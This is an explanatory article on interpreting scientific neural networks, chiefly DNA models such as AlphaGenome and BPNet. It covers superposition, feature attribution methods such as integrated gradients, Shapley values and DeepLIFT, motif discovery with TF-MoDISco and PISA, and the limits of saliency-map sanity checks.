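# What feature attribution, probing and concept extraction reveal about scientific neural networks

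## What it means for a scientific model to have learned something

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings. To train it, researchers feed it examples, compare its outputs with the correct answers and change the settings slightly to reduce the error, many thousands of times over. Scientists now train such networks on DNA, proteins, cells, signals from particle detectors and simulations of moving bodies, and the resulting scientific models often predict better than any theory a person has written down. But training produces only a file of numbers, with no written laws and no labels explaining what any number is for. Interpretability research is the attempt to work out what such a network has learned.

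The running example is AlphaGenome, a neural network that makes predictions from DNA. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same DNA, a sequence of the four letters A, C, G and T, yet a liver cell and a muscle cell switch on different genes. Much of this control lies in DNA that encodes no protein, which also contains more than 98% of the genetic variation observed in humans. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues built AlphaGenome at Google DeepMind and described it in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026). The network takes in a stretch of one million letters and predicts 5,930 human "tracks". Each track gives a value for every position, or every short block of positions, along the DNA, such as how much RNA (the working copy of a gene) a certain tissue makes from that spot, or how open the DNA is to proteins there. AlphaGenome matched or beat the best competing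 model in 25 of 26 tests of predicting what a change in the DNA does.

### Layers, activations and the missing theory

A DNA model first turns each letter into four numbers, three zeros and a one whose place identifies the letter. Each letter at its position in the sequence is an input feature. The numbers then pass through a stack of layers. A typical layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing negative results with zero. The list of numbers a layer outputs for one input is the layer's activation, and each entry in the list is a neuron. In AlphaGenome, convolutional layers slide small pattern detectors along the sequence to find local arrangements of letters. Transformer layers combine information from distant positions, such as those of a gene and an enhancer, a piece of DNA that can raise the gene's activity from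 far away.

Training adjusts a model's weights until its predictions resemble measurements, and any weights that achieve this are acceptable, even if they don't encode an explanation. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, compare a well-trained DNA model to a virtual assay, a stand-in for a laboratory measurement. An assay gives a reading for each sample but doesn't explain it. They also note that broad searches over network designs routinely find several models of similar accuracy, so a good score is weak evidence about which computation produced it.

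### Concepts as directions

A network's representation of an input is the way its activations encode information about that input. A concept is a reusable unit of information that helps with the task. In a DNA model, one candidate is "a binding site for protein X starts here". Many proteins that control genes attach to a short, recognisable pattern of DNA letters called a motif. A network that predicts thousands of tracks benefits from detecting the motif once and reusing the result for many of them.

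Such a concept could correspond to a direction in the space of possible activations. An activation of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and an activation of a thousand numbers is likewise a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is an arrow *d* of length one, and the distance that an activation *h* extends along it is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …. AlphaGenome is designed to compute each predicted track, apart from the counts of splice junctions, as a weighted sum of the numbers in its final representation, so each of those tracks has its own direction there.

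The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that the network also stores the concepts it formed along the way as directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave it the form most researchers now use. If concepts 1, 2, 3 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, x₃, …, and have directions W₁, W₂, W₃, …, then the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …. The paper's main theoretical reason is that networks consist mostly of weighted sums, and a weighted sum can pick up a concept stored along a direction in a single step. An older observation also supports the hypothesis. In networks that turn words into lists of numbers, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result near "queen".

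"Linear" has several meanings here, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three of them: a simple classifier can read the concept from the activations, pushing the activation along a direction changes the output, and the activation as a whole is a sum of such directions. These properties don't always occur together. For example, *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a classifier may separate the values of a concept well even when there is no consistent direction along which to manipulate the concept.

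Few specialists now defend the hypothesis that every concept has a direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it almost certainly false for transformer language models, where some concepts lie along curves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats a weaker version, that some concepts have directions, as a useful approximation. Most of this evidence comes from language models. The approximation is a sensible starting point for a DNA model, but researchers have to check it for each concept.

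### Superposition and the puzzle of single neurons

A thousand-dimensional space has at most a thousand mutually perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can store more concepts than that by using directions that aren't all perpendicular, which they called superposition. Their smallest demonstration used five invented concepts and an activation of two numbers. The network had to compress the five concepts' strengths *x* into the activation *h = Wx* and then rebuild them as *ReLU(Wᵀh + b)*, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and *b* is a list of adjustable offsets. When all five concepts were usually present, the network stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each concept was rare, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

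This scheme depends on concepts being rare. Suppose one concept is present at strength 1 and the other four are absent. Reading along either neighbouring arrow, 72 degrees away, gives 0.31 instead of zero, and reading along either of the two far arrows, 144 degrees away, gives −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a small negative offset removes the 0.31 but also understates the concept that is present. The scheme breaks down when several concepts appear together and their errors add up. But if each concept appears in one input out of a hundred, independently of the rest, any given pair appears together in only one input out of ten thousand.

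This trade-off seems worthwhile for regulatory DNA, since the letters that determine a gene's activity are, according to Nagai and colleagues, sparse relative to the background. That is an inference, however. Elhage and colleagues had to use made-up data because nobody has a list of the true concepts in a real network, and they said it was very unclear how much of what they found carries over to real networks.

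Superposition would explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Each neuron is one axis of the activation space. If a network stores concepts along more directions than it has axes, most directions must have components along several axes, so each neuron responds partly to several concepts. In a DNA model, one neuron might respond both to a splice site and to an unrelated binding motif. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the standard example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes. In the simplest, a network with two neurons stores two concepts along perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons' axes, so both neurons respond to both concepts even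 though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

In October 2026, Cammarata challenged this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the AI company Goodfire, arguing that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the classic examples. Cammarata proposes that a neuron comes to respond to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, and calls the whole account a working hypothesis.

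Later measurements support part of it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a related model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They found that most neurons had one dominant role but some were polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at the same moment in at most about 1% of sampled cases. A neuron could still serve unrelated inputs at different times. However, across 23 open models, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

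All of this concerns image and language models, so it is still unclear whether the neurons of a DNA model can be interpreted individually. Directions in activation space remain the more general unit, since a neuron is the direction along one axis.

### Three questions to put to a network

Feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to a given output. For DNA, the most direct method is in-silico mutagenesis, which changes one letter at a time in the computer and records how far the prediction moves. Avsec and colleagues did this around one segment of the gene *U2SURP*, using AlphaGenome to predict splicing. Splicing is the step in which a cell cuts pieces out of an RNA copy and joins what remains. The letters with the largest effects formed known splicing motifs.

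Probing tests whether a known property can be read from a middle layer of a network, without changing the input. The researcher must first choose the property, such as "contains a splice site". They then collect the layer's activations for many sequences with and without it, and train a small model, the probe, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on sequences it wasn't trained on, the layer contains information about the property in a form the probe can use.

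Concept extraction searches a network's activations for recurring directions without starting from a list of concepts. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Of the three families of methods, only concept extraction could find a concept biologists do not already have, but researchers must then work out what each new direction means.

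### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A result from any of these methods may support one of four quite different claims.

| Claim | What it says | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | The activations contain the information | A probe predicts the property on fresh inputs, and does better than on an untrained network |
| Used | The network's output depends on it | A causal intervention: researchers change the activation and the output changes |
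| General | The pattern holds in new data | The pattern reappears in other laboratories, people, genes or species |
| Causal | The pattern reflects a cause in the world | Researchers change the thing itself and the outcome changes |

A probe can decode information that a network does not use for its predictions. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory trains a network to predict how active a gene is in liver cells from the DNA beside it. A probe on a middle layer detects, almost without error, whether the sequence contains a certain run of repeated letters. When the researchers erase the corresponding direction, the predictions do not change, because the information came in with the input and no later layer used it.

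Another direction tracks the share of Gs and Cs in the sequence. Erasing it ruins the predictions, so the network does use it. But measurements from a second laboratory show no relation between this share and activity. The first laboratory's chemistry copied DNA rich in G and C more efficiently, which inflated their readings. The laboratory was a confounder, a variable that makes a pattern predictive even though the pattern is not a cause.

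Finally, the network relies on a short motif that is associated with high gene activity in every laboratory and every donor. When the researchers delete the motif from the DNA of living cells, the gene's activity does not change. The motif predicts activity because it nearly always occurs next to the site where the controlling protein binds, so the pattern is general but not causal.

Whether a pattern is general or causal is a fact about the world, unlike decodability and use, which are facts about the network. A pattern can therefore be both general and causal even if the network does not use it.

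Real DNA models have the same problem. In 2023 *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* tested four networks, including Enformer, then a leading model, on 421 people. The networks explained why one gene is more active than another, but they poorly explained why the same gene is more active in one person than in another, and they often got the direction of a variant's effect wrong. *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression* found the same problem using data from 839 people and traced it to rules about motifs that the networks had not learned well enough. These models were trained on a single reference genome, so their training data contained only one version of each gene.

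In *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026) trained Enformer further on personal genomes paired with measurements of gene activity in blood. The resulting model predicted well for new people, but for genes it had not seen in training, it did much worse than models trained directly on those genes. Researchers who claim that a model's performance holds in new data therefore need to specify how the data are new. Drusinsky and colleagues observe that a model that had fully learned the causal rules should also predict well for new genes.

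AlphaGenome has narrowed the gap but not closed it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scores 0.80 at predicting whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity, while the best competing model scores 0.75. Without extra training, it scores 0.68 at distinguishing likely causal variants from others at similar distances from the gene.

### Why scientific models make a good test

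Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that feature attribution, probing and sparse autoencoders can all produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using the standard analysis of the day, obtained brain regions that predicted emotion. An explanation can therefore be plausible but meaningless, so it needs some external check.

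That check is hard to do for a language model, because there is no agreed list of what a network must know to continue a paragraph. Biology and physics sometimes provide such a list. Splice sites have known motifs, many proteins have measured structures, and a pendulum obeys an equation. For example, a laboratory study had already characterised a small DNA insertion that some leukaemia patients carry near the gene *TAL1*. AlphaGenome predicts that the insertion raises the gene's activity from 7,500 DNA letters away, and in-silico mutagenesis of the altered sequence highlights the binding motif of the protein MYB, which agrees with the laboratory study's explanation.

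A match of this kind is stronger evidence when the researchers did not choose the example already knowing the answer. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because either the method has produced an inaccurate description of the network or the network has learned the wrong thing. Nagai and colleagues think the second possibility deserves more attention than it gets, because an accurate description of a model that generalises poorly will still mislead a biologist.

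## How feature attribution assigns credit to inputs

A feature attribution method starts with an input x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) and one number f(x) that a network predicts from it, such as the activity of a certain gene in liver cells. The method gives each xᵢ a share of the credit for f(x). Common methods can give completely different results for the same network and input because they define credit differently.

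Suppose a gene has two binding sites for the same protein, and either site alone is enough to switch the gene fully on. Let x₁ be 1 if the first site is intact and 0 if it is destroyed, let x₂ describe the second site in the same way, and let

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂),

which is the smaller of 1 and the sum. The gene is off at (0,0) and fully on in the other three cases. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a small network that computes this function to show where several popular methods go wrong. Take a cell with both sites intact, so that the input is (1,1). How much credit should each site get?

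### Gradients and single mutations

The simplest measure of an input's credit is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure used to compute gradients during training, gives the gradient for every input feature in one backward pass. If the output is x₁ + x₂ capped at 1, both gradients are 0 at (1,1), because the sum is 2 and lowering either input to 0.99 leaves the output at 1.

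Gradient times input multiplies each input's value by its slope, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a linear model, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, this product is wᵢxᵢ, the amount that the input adds to the output. For DNA, where each letter is encoded as three zeros and a one, the multiplication keeps only the slope for the letter that is present. The two binding sites still get no credit, because their slopes are 0 and 1 × 0 is 0.

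In-silico mutagenesis measures how much the model's output changes when a letter is replaced, instead of using a slope. The score for putting letter b at position i is f(x with b at position i) − f(x). Each position has three alternative letters, so a full scan of 1,000 letters takes 3,000 predictions on top of the original one. In the example, where a mutation destroys one whole site, destroying the first site scores f(0,1) − f(1,1) = 1 − 1 = 0, and destroying the second also scores 0.

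Each of these zeros is correct. For a geneticist who wants to know whether a single mutation will silence a patient's gene, zero is the right answer, because the second site takes over. But the zeros don't mean that the sites have no effect on the network's output, which falls from 1 to 0 if both are destroyed.

### Integrated gradients

People who blame an outcome on a cause usually have in mind what would have happened without it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, built this comparison into their method, integrated gradients. It needs a baseline x′, a reference input that represents absence. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradients on the way:

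IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the line covered so far. With the baseline (0,0), both sites have strength α at that point, so the output is min(1, 2α). Each gradient is 1 until α reaches one half, then 0 because the output has reached its cap. Each gradient therefore averages 0.5 along the line. Multiplying by the change in xᵢ, which is 1, gives each site a credit of 0.5.

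The two credits add up to 1, which is f(1,1) − f(0,0). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it holds for practically any network because it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by summing gradients at 20 to 300 points. The credit of 0.5 is a fair share of the whole rise from "no sites" to "two sites", and it doesn't mean that losing one site would halve the gene's activity.

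The straight line is only one possible path. Another goes from (0,0) to (1,0) and then to (1,1). The first leg raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so the first site gets all the credit. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that credits from other paths still satisfy completeness and the method's other axioms, except possibly symmetry, which requires interchangeable input features to receive equal credit.

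Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight-line path is the only one that satisfies symmetry, but other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gave new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. These give the method a sound mathematical basis, but they concern how to divide credit fairly among inputs and don't show that the credits correspond to anything in a cell.

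### Shapley values and their shortcuts

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Applied to a network, it adds the input features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output changes when xᵢ arrives. The two sites have only two possible orders. If site 1 comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and site 2 adds nothing. If site 2 comes first, the roles swap. Each site averages 0.5. The general formula is

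φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every group of input features that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the group, and f(S) is the prediction when only that group is present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that six existing attribution methods all describe a prediction as a starting value plus one credit for each input feature. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The starting value and credits must sum to the prediction, an absent feature must get no credit, and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. The proof assumes a fixed meaning of "absent". Their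 own method, SHAP, handles absent features by averaging the prediction over the values they might have taken, given the features that are present.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on the redundant sites, but they don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with the baseline (0,0) and the input (1,3), which could represent two proteins that work only as a pair, with the first in short supply. Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is the smaller value, so integrated gradients gives it the full credit of 1. Shapley values give each protein 0.5 because neither has any effect without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. A researcher would want integrated gradients here to find the bottleneck and Shapley values to find all the necessary parts.

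Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for a DNA sequence of 1,000 letters, because the letters form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's shortcuts, switches random groups of input features on and off and fits a weighted linear model to the resulting predictions. They chose the weights so that the fitted coefficients would equal the Shapley values if every group were included.

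Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT is much faster. It compares every neuron's activation on the input with its activation on the baseline and passes the differences backwards in a single sweep. In the example, x₁ + x₂ rises from 0 to 2 while the capped output rises from 0 to 1, so each unit of change in the sum gets a credit of 0.5. Each site changed by 1, so each receives 0.5. However, DeepLIFT's credits can depend on how a network computes its output. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that two networks with identical outputs for every input may get different credits, which can't happen with integrated gradients. Deep SHAP averages DeepLIFT's credits over many baselines to approximate Shapley values, according to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023).

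The gap between 0 and 0.5 also appears in real models. In *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict where yeast DNA wraps around nucleosomes, protein spools that each hold about 150 letters of DNA. Their supplement compares Deep SHAP, mutagenesis and the plain gradient on the same stretch of DNA. Deep SHAP and mutagenesis both found the main motif, but mutagenesis gave much less credit to the DNA on the spool. The researchers attribute this to many letters there each having a small effect, so no single mutation matters much even though the letters together matter a great deal. They advise against using the plain gradient at all because its maps were poor.

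### Choosing a baseline for DNA

A black image is a natural baseline for an image model, but DNA has no equivalent blank sequence. Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results either by replacing each letter with the average frequencies of A, C, G and T or by shuffling the original sequence. The *pisa* function in the tangermeme software uses 20 shuffled versions by default, each with the same counts of neighbouring letter pairs as the original.

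The choice of baseline can change the result. If the baseline for the two sites is (0,1) instead of (0,0), the output is 1 at both ends of the line, so by completeness the total credit is zero. Similarly, a real motif would lose its credit if the baseline were a shuffled sequence that happened to contain a working binding site, which is one reason to average over several shuffled sequences.

### From single letters to motifs

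A map of credits for one stretch of DNA shows which letters mattered there. To learn a rule, biologists need patterns that recur across thousands of stretches. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021), in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, worked out a route from one to the other that researchers still follow. (Avsec is also the first author of the AlphaGenome paper.)

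BPNet is a convolutional network that predicts where four proteins, Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4, bind to DNA in mouse embryonic stem cells. These proteins help keep the cells able to become any cell type. The training data came from ChIP-nexus, an experiment that pulls out a protein together with the DNA it has bound, then uses an enzyme to trim the DNA back to the protein's edge, which gives the binding position almost to the letter. The dataset contains 147,974 bound regions of 1,000 letters each, and BPNet predicts the binding profile of a region from its letters alone. On chromosomes excluded from training, it located the peaks within a region about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. It was much worse at predicting the total amount of binding, where its predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.62, compared with 0.94 between repeats.

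Avsec and colleagues then used DeepLIFT to assign each letter credit for each protein's binding. DeepLIFT explains a single number, but BPNet predicts one for each position on each strand, so they combined the predictions into a weighted sum that gives more weight to positions with strong binding. Their baseline replaced every letter with zeros because the resulting credits agreed best with in-silico mutagenesis.

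The program TF-MoDISco turns these maps into motifs. It picks out short stretches, called seqlets, whose credits are higher than expected from shuffled sequences. It then extends each seqlet to 70 letters, compares the seqlets in pairs, lines them up and sorts similar ones into clusters. Averaging the credits within a cluster gives a motif that shows how much each letter matters at each position, rather than only how often it occurs, as in an ordinary motif.

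TF-MoDISco found 51 patterns, 18 of them more than 40 letters long. Most of these long patterns came from retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that have copied themselves around the genome. Since the copies are nearly identical, a method based on letter frequency can't identify which letters a protein needs. The averaged credits, however, were high only for short segments within the long patterns.

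The other 33 patterns all looked like binding motifs, and Avsec and colleagues chose 11 to represent them. These included the known motifs of Sox2 and Klf4, a joint motif where Oct4 and Sox2 bind side by side, and motifs for Zic3 and Esrrb, two proteins the team measured only after BPNet found their motifs. Five networks trained on different parts of the data gave largely the same motifs. An outside check used data from another group, which had removed Oct4 or Sox2 from cells and recorded which DNA became less open. The affected regions contained more of the sites ranked highly by BPNet's credits than sites ranked highly by two standard motif-finding programs.

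### Testing the spacing between motifs

To find out how motifs work together, Avsec and colleagues experimented on the trained network. They placed motif A in random DNA and recorded the predicted height of the binding peak, averaged over many random sequences. Then they added motif B at a chosen distance and recorded the height again. The ratio of the two heights, corrected for signal spilling over from B, measures how much B helps the protein bind at A. They repeated this over a range of distances to get a curve for each pair of motifs. They also took real DNA that contained both motifs and replaced one of them with random letters. The effects were smaller, but the curves had similar shapes.

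Nanog had the most unusual curve. A nearby Sox2 motif or second Nanog motif raised its predicted binding, most strongly within 35 letters, and the effect rose and fell as the distance between the motifs increased. The pattern of credit around Nanog motifs repeated about every 10.5 letters, one full turn of the DNA helix. Nanog therefore seems to bind best when the partner motif lies on the same face of the DNA. Although a Sox2 motif increased Nanog's predicted binding, a Nanog motif had no effect on Sox2's. The joint Oct4–Sox2 motif increased the predicted binding of Sox2, Nanog and, to a lesser degree, Klf4 at distances of up to about 150 letters, which fits earlier evidence that Oct4 and Sox2 open up tightly packed DNA.

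In the real genome, Nanog motifs also tend to lie at multiples of about 10.5 letters from each other and from Sox2 motifs, and pairs at the preferred distances had higher measured binding. *MEPP*, which relates motif positions to measured binding, used over three million sequences and a different type of binding measurement. It also found a period of about 10 letters for Sox2 motifs around Nanog motifs, so the spacing rule does not depend on BPNet alone. Simply counting the most common distances would have been misleading, because 83% of them came from retrotransposons.

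Avsec and colleagues edited the DNA of living stem cells in a region with a Sox2 motif, a Nanog motif and periodic Nanog binding. They changed two letters in one motif or the other. Breaking the Sox2 motif removed Sox2 from its site and weakened Nanog binding across the region, including at the intact Nanog motif. Breaking the Nanog motif removed Nanog from its site and weakened Nanog binding nearby, but didn't affect Sox2 binding. BPNet had predicted these effects. The edits are good evidence that the Sox2 motif helps cause Nanog binding in this region. They don't test the spacing rule in the same way, because they didn't change the distance between the motifs.

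In 2025, *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* applied the same approach to five proteins in mouse trophoblast stem cells, the precursors of the placenta, and mapped the combinations of motifs that guide the proteins' binding.

### One output position at a time

The BPNet analysis reduced a whole binding profile to one number before assigning credit. Nagai and colleagues warn that how researchers do this can strongly affect the result. McAnany and colleagues, some of whom had worked on BPNet, avoid this step with PISA (pairwise influence by sequence attribution), which computes a separate set of credits for every position in the predicted profile. These credits form a grid in which the entry P(i→j) is the approximate Shapley value of letter i for the prediction at position j. The software's documentation, BPReveal's *PISA*, describes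 this as measuring how a letter affects one position rather than a whole window.

The grid shows how far a motif's influence reaches. Near the mouse gene *Lefty1*, the joint Oct4–Sox2 motif affects predicted Oct4 binding across about 150 letters, while Nanog motifs affect Nanog binding only nearby. Averages over 400 examples of each motif confirmed the difference.

It also reveals motifs whose effects cancel out. In a model that predicts how open the DNA is in fruit fly embryos, McAnany and colleagues found that repeats of the letters CA lower the prediction at the repeat and raise it on both sides. The credits can sum to nearly zero over the window, so an ordinary map may miss the motif. When the team replaced 712 of these repeats with random letters in the model's input, the dip and the rises on either side flattened out, while the total barely changed.

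PISA also helped remove a confounder. Laboratories map nucleosomes by digesting the exposed DNA with an enzyme called MNase and sequencing the fragments that the nucleosomes protected. But MNase cuts more readily at certain letters, and a network trained on the data learns this bias along with the biology. McAnany and colleagues had trained their yeast model to predict the left and right ends of the fragments separately. They reasoned that a letter that positions a nucleosome should affect both ends equally, while a letter that affects only the end beside it probably reflects the enzyme's bias. They isolated this bias by subtracting one end's grid from the other's, and then removed it. The peak in their measure of the remaining bias fell from 0.87 to 0.03.

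They then used the corrected model to redesign a stretch of yeast DNA near the gene *PHO5*. A search program proposed three single-letter changes, two of which created a binding motif for the protein Abf1. The model predicted that these changes would make a nucleosome slide aside, and it did so in living yeast. Only one of two further designs behaved as predicted. Three designs are too few to estimate a success rate.

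For larger models such as AlphaGenome, the amount of computation required influences the choice of method. A backward pass attributes a single output number to every input letter, whereas a mutation shows how changing one letter affects every output. AlphaGenome's developers used mutagenesis for the *U2SURP* and *TAL1* examples, which each concerned a short stretch of DNA. Scanning the model's full input of one million letters would take three million predictions. PISA could in principle work on AlphaGenome, since it suits any model that makes a prediction for each position, but it needs a separate attribution for each one. Even with the much smaller yeast model, applying PISA to the whole genome took several days on three high-end graphics processors.

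Nagai and colleagues recommend using attribution to suggest hypotheses, then testing them with experiments on the model. Deleting a motif shows whether it is necessary for the prediction. Inserting it into many random sequences shows whether it is enough by itself to produce the prediction, and moving it shows the effect of spacing.

### What the credits leave out

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give each of two sites a credit of 0.5 under at least three different rules. The sites could be redundant, as in the example, the gene could need both, or each site could independently add half of the activity.

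| Rule at input (1,1), baseline (0,0) | Credit per site, integrated gradients or Shapley | Drop when one site is lost | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Redundant: min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Both needed: x₁ × x₂ | 0.5 | 1 | +1 |

The last column is f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0), the joint effect minus the sum of the two separate effects. Measuring it takes double mutations. A stretch of 1,000 letters has 499,500 pairs of positions and nine ways to change each pair, which would require about 4.5 million predictions, so researchers usually test whole motifs instead. Nagai and colleagues add that an apparent interaction may not come from contact between the motifs. For example, a ceiling on what the experiment can measure would produce the same −1 as a real backup site.

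Feature attribution assigns credit to positions in one input, so researchers still have to work out what the high-scoring positions have in common. TF-MoDISco finds the recurring patterns, which researchers then compare with a catalogue of known motifs to identify the protein. This match can be ambiguous because related proteins often have nearly the same motif. *Synergistic and antagonistic activities of IRF8 and FOS enhancer pairs* used a model related to BPNet to find high-scoring motifs in DNA that controls an immune-cell gene, and cautioned that experiments still had to confirm which proteins bind there.

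The credits also don't show how the network gets from letters to prediction. In BPNet, the letters of a Sox2 motif get credit for both Sox2 and Nanog binding. The network might detect "a Sox2 site" once, in a middle layer, and use that concept for both predictions, or it might recognise the same letters separately for each. The credits could be identical either way, so the two can be distinguished only by examining the activations between input and output.

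## When attribution maps mislead

Avsec and colleagues could trust BPNet's motifs partly because experiments that edited living cells supported them. Researchers often have no such experiment and judge an attribution map by its appearance, which is unreliable. A map can look sensible because it traces the outline of the input. It can also describe the network accurately but highlight something unrelated to the phenomenon under study.

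### Maps that barely depend on the network

A simple test of an attribution map is to destroy what the network has learned and see whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, until every layer was random. They also randomised single layers while keeping the rest. Finally, they trained new networks on images with shuffled labels, to more than 95% training accuracy. These new networks could only have memorised the labels, since they did no better than chance on new images.

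The plain gradient passed these tests, and so did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, and its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a network. The outline of a bird looks like a reasonable explanation for the answer "bird", so the problem is hard to notice by eye.

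With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, because both methods multiply by the input and so preserve some of its shape. But the signs of the credits changed almost at once. The rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero with signs included, though it stayed well above zero when they were ignored. This problem should be milder for DNA, because each letter enters the network as a single 1, so multiplying by the input can't produce an outline.

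Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later argued, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, that the choice of images had affected the test's outcome. If a picture contains one handwritten digit on an empty background, a correct map and a map of a random network may both highlight the digit. They therefore built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this time, highlighting just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map should depend on the network but consider the test too weak to choose between methods.

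Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a method that outputs pure noise scores very well on the test, because two maps of noise don't resemble each other. The test can also give good methods low scores. It randomises the network from the output downwards, so the early layers stay intact for much of the procedure. If those layers ignore part of an image, a correct map should leave that part blank both before and after randomisation, and this similarity lowers the score. When Binder and colleagues replaced patches of images with blurred copies, guided backpropagation was better than the gradient or integrated gradients at identifying the patches that affected the prediction.

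DeepLIFT, the method used for BPNet, does respond to the network's weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that it was sensitive to randomising them, as were all the other methods tested that leave gradients unmodified.

*GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to Aurora, a foundation model for weather. With three forecasts and five sets of random weights, the maps from integrated gradients went flat in all 15 runs, keeping on average about 0.006% of their original strength. This is weak evidence for integrated gradients, because almost any method that tracks the output would have passed. The randomised networks must have barely responded to their input, since the maps from RISE, a method that hides random regions of the input and records how the forecast changes, also went flat every time. Koprolin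 and colleagues say that a trustworthy map must pass the test, but that passing is not enough to establish scientific validity.

### Credits that fit opposite behaviours

An attribution map may depend on the network and still not answer the researcher's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved this for a broad group of methods that includes integrated gradients and SHAP.

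The proof assumes that the attribution method is complete, meaning that the credits add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference value. It also assumes that the method is linear, so if a model is a weighted sum of simpler models, its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs. Finally, it assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, so that a model's behaviour near one input places few limits on its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this last assumption. Under these assumptions, a researcher who uses the credits to infer how the model behaves near the current input, for instance whether a small increase in one feature would raise the output, can do no better than guess at random.

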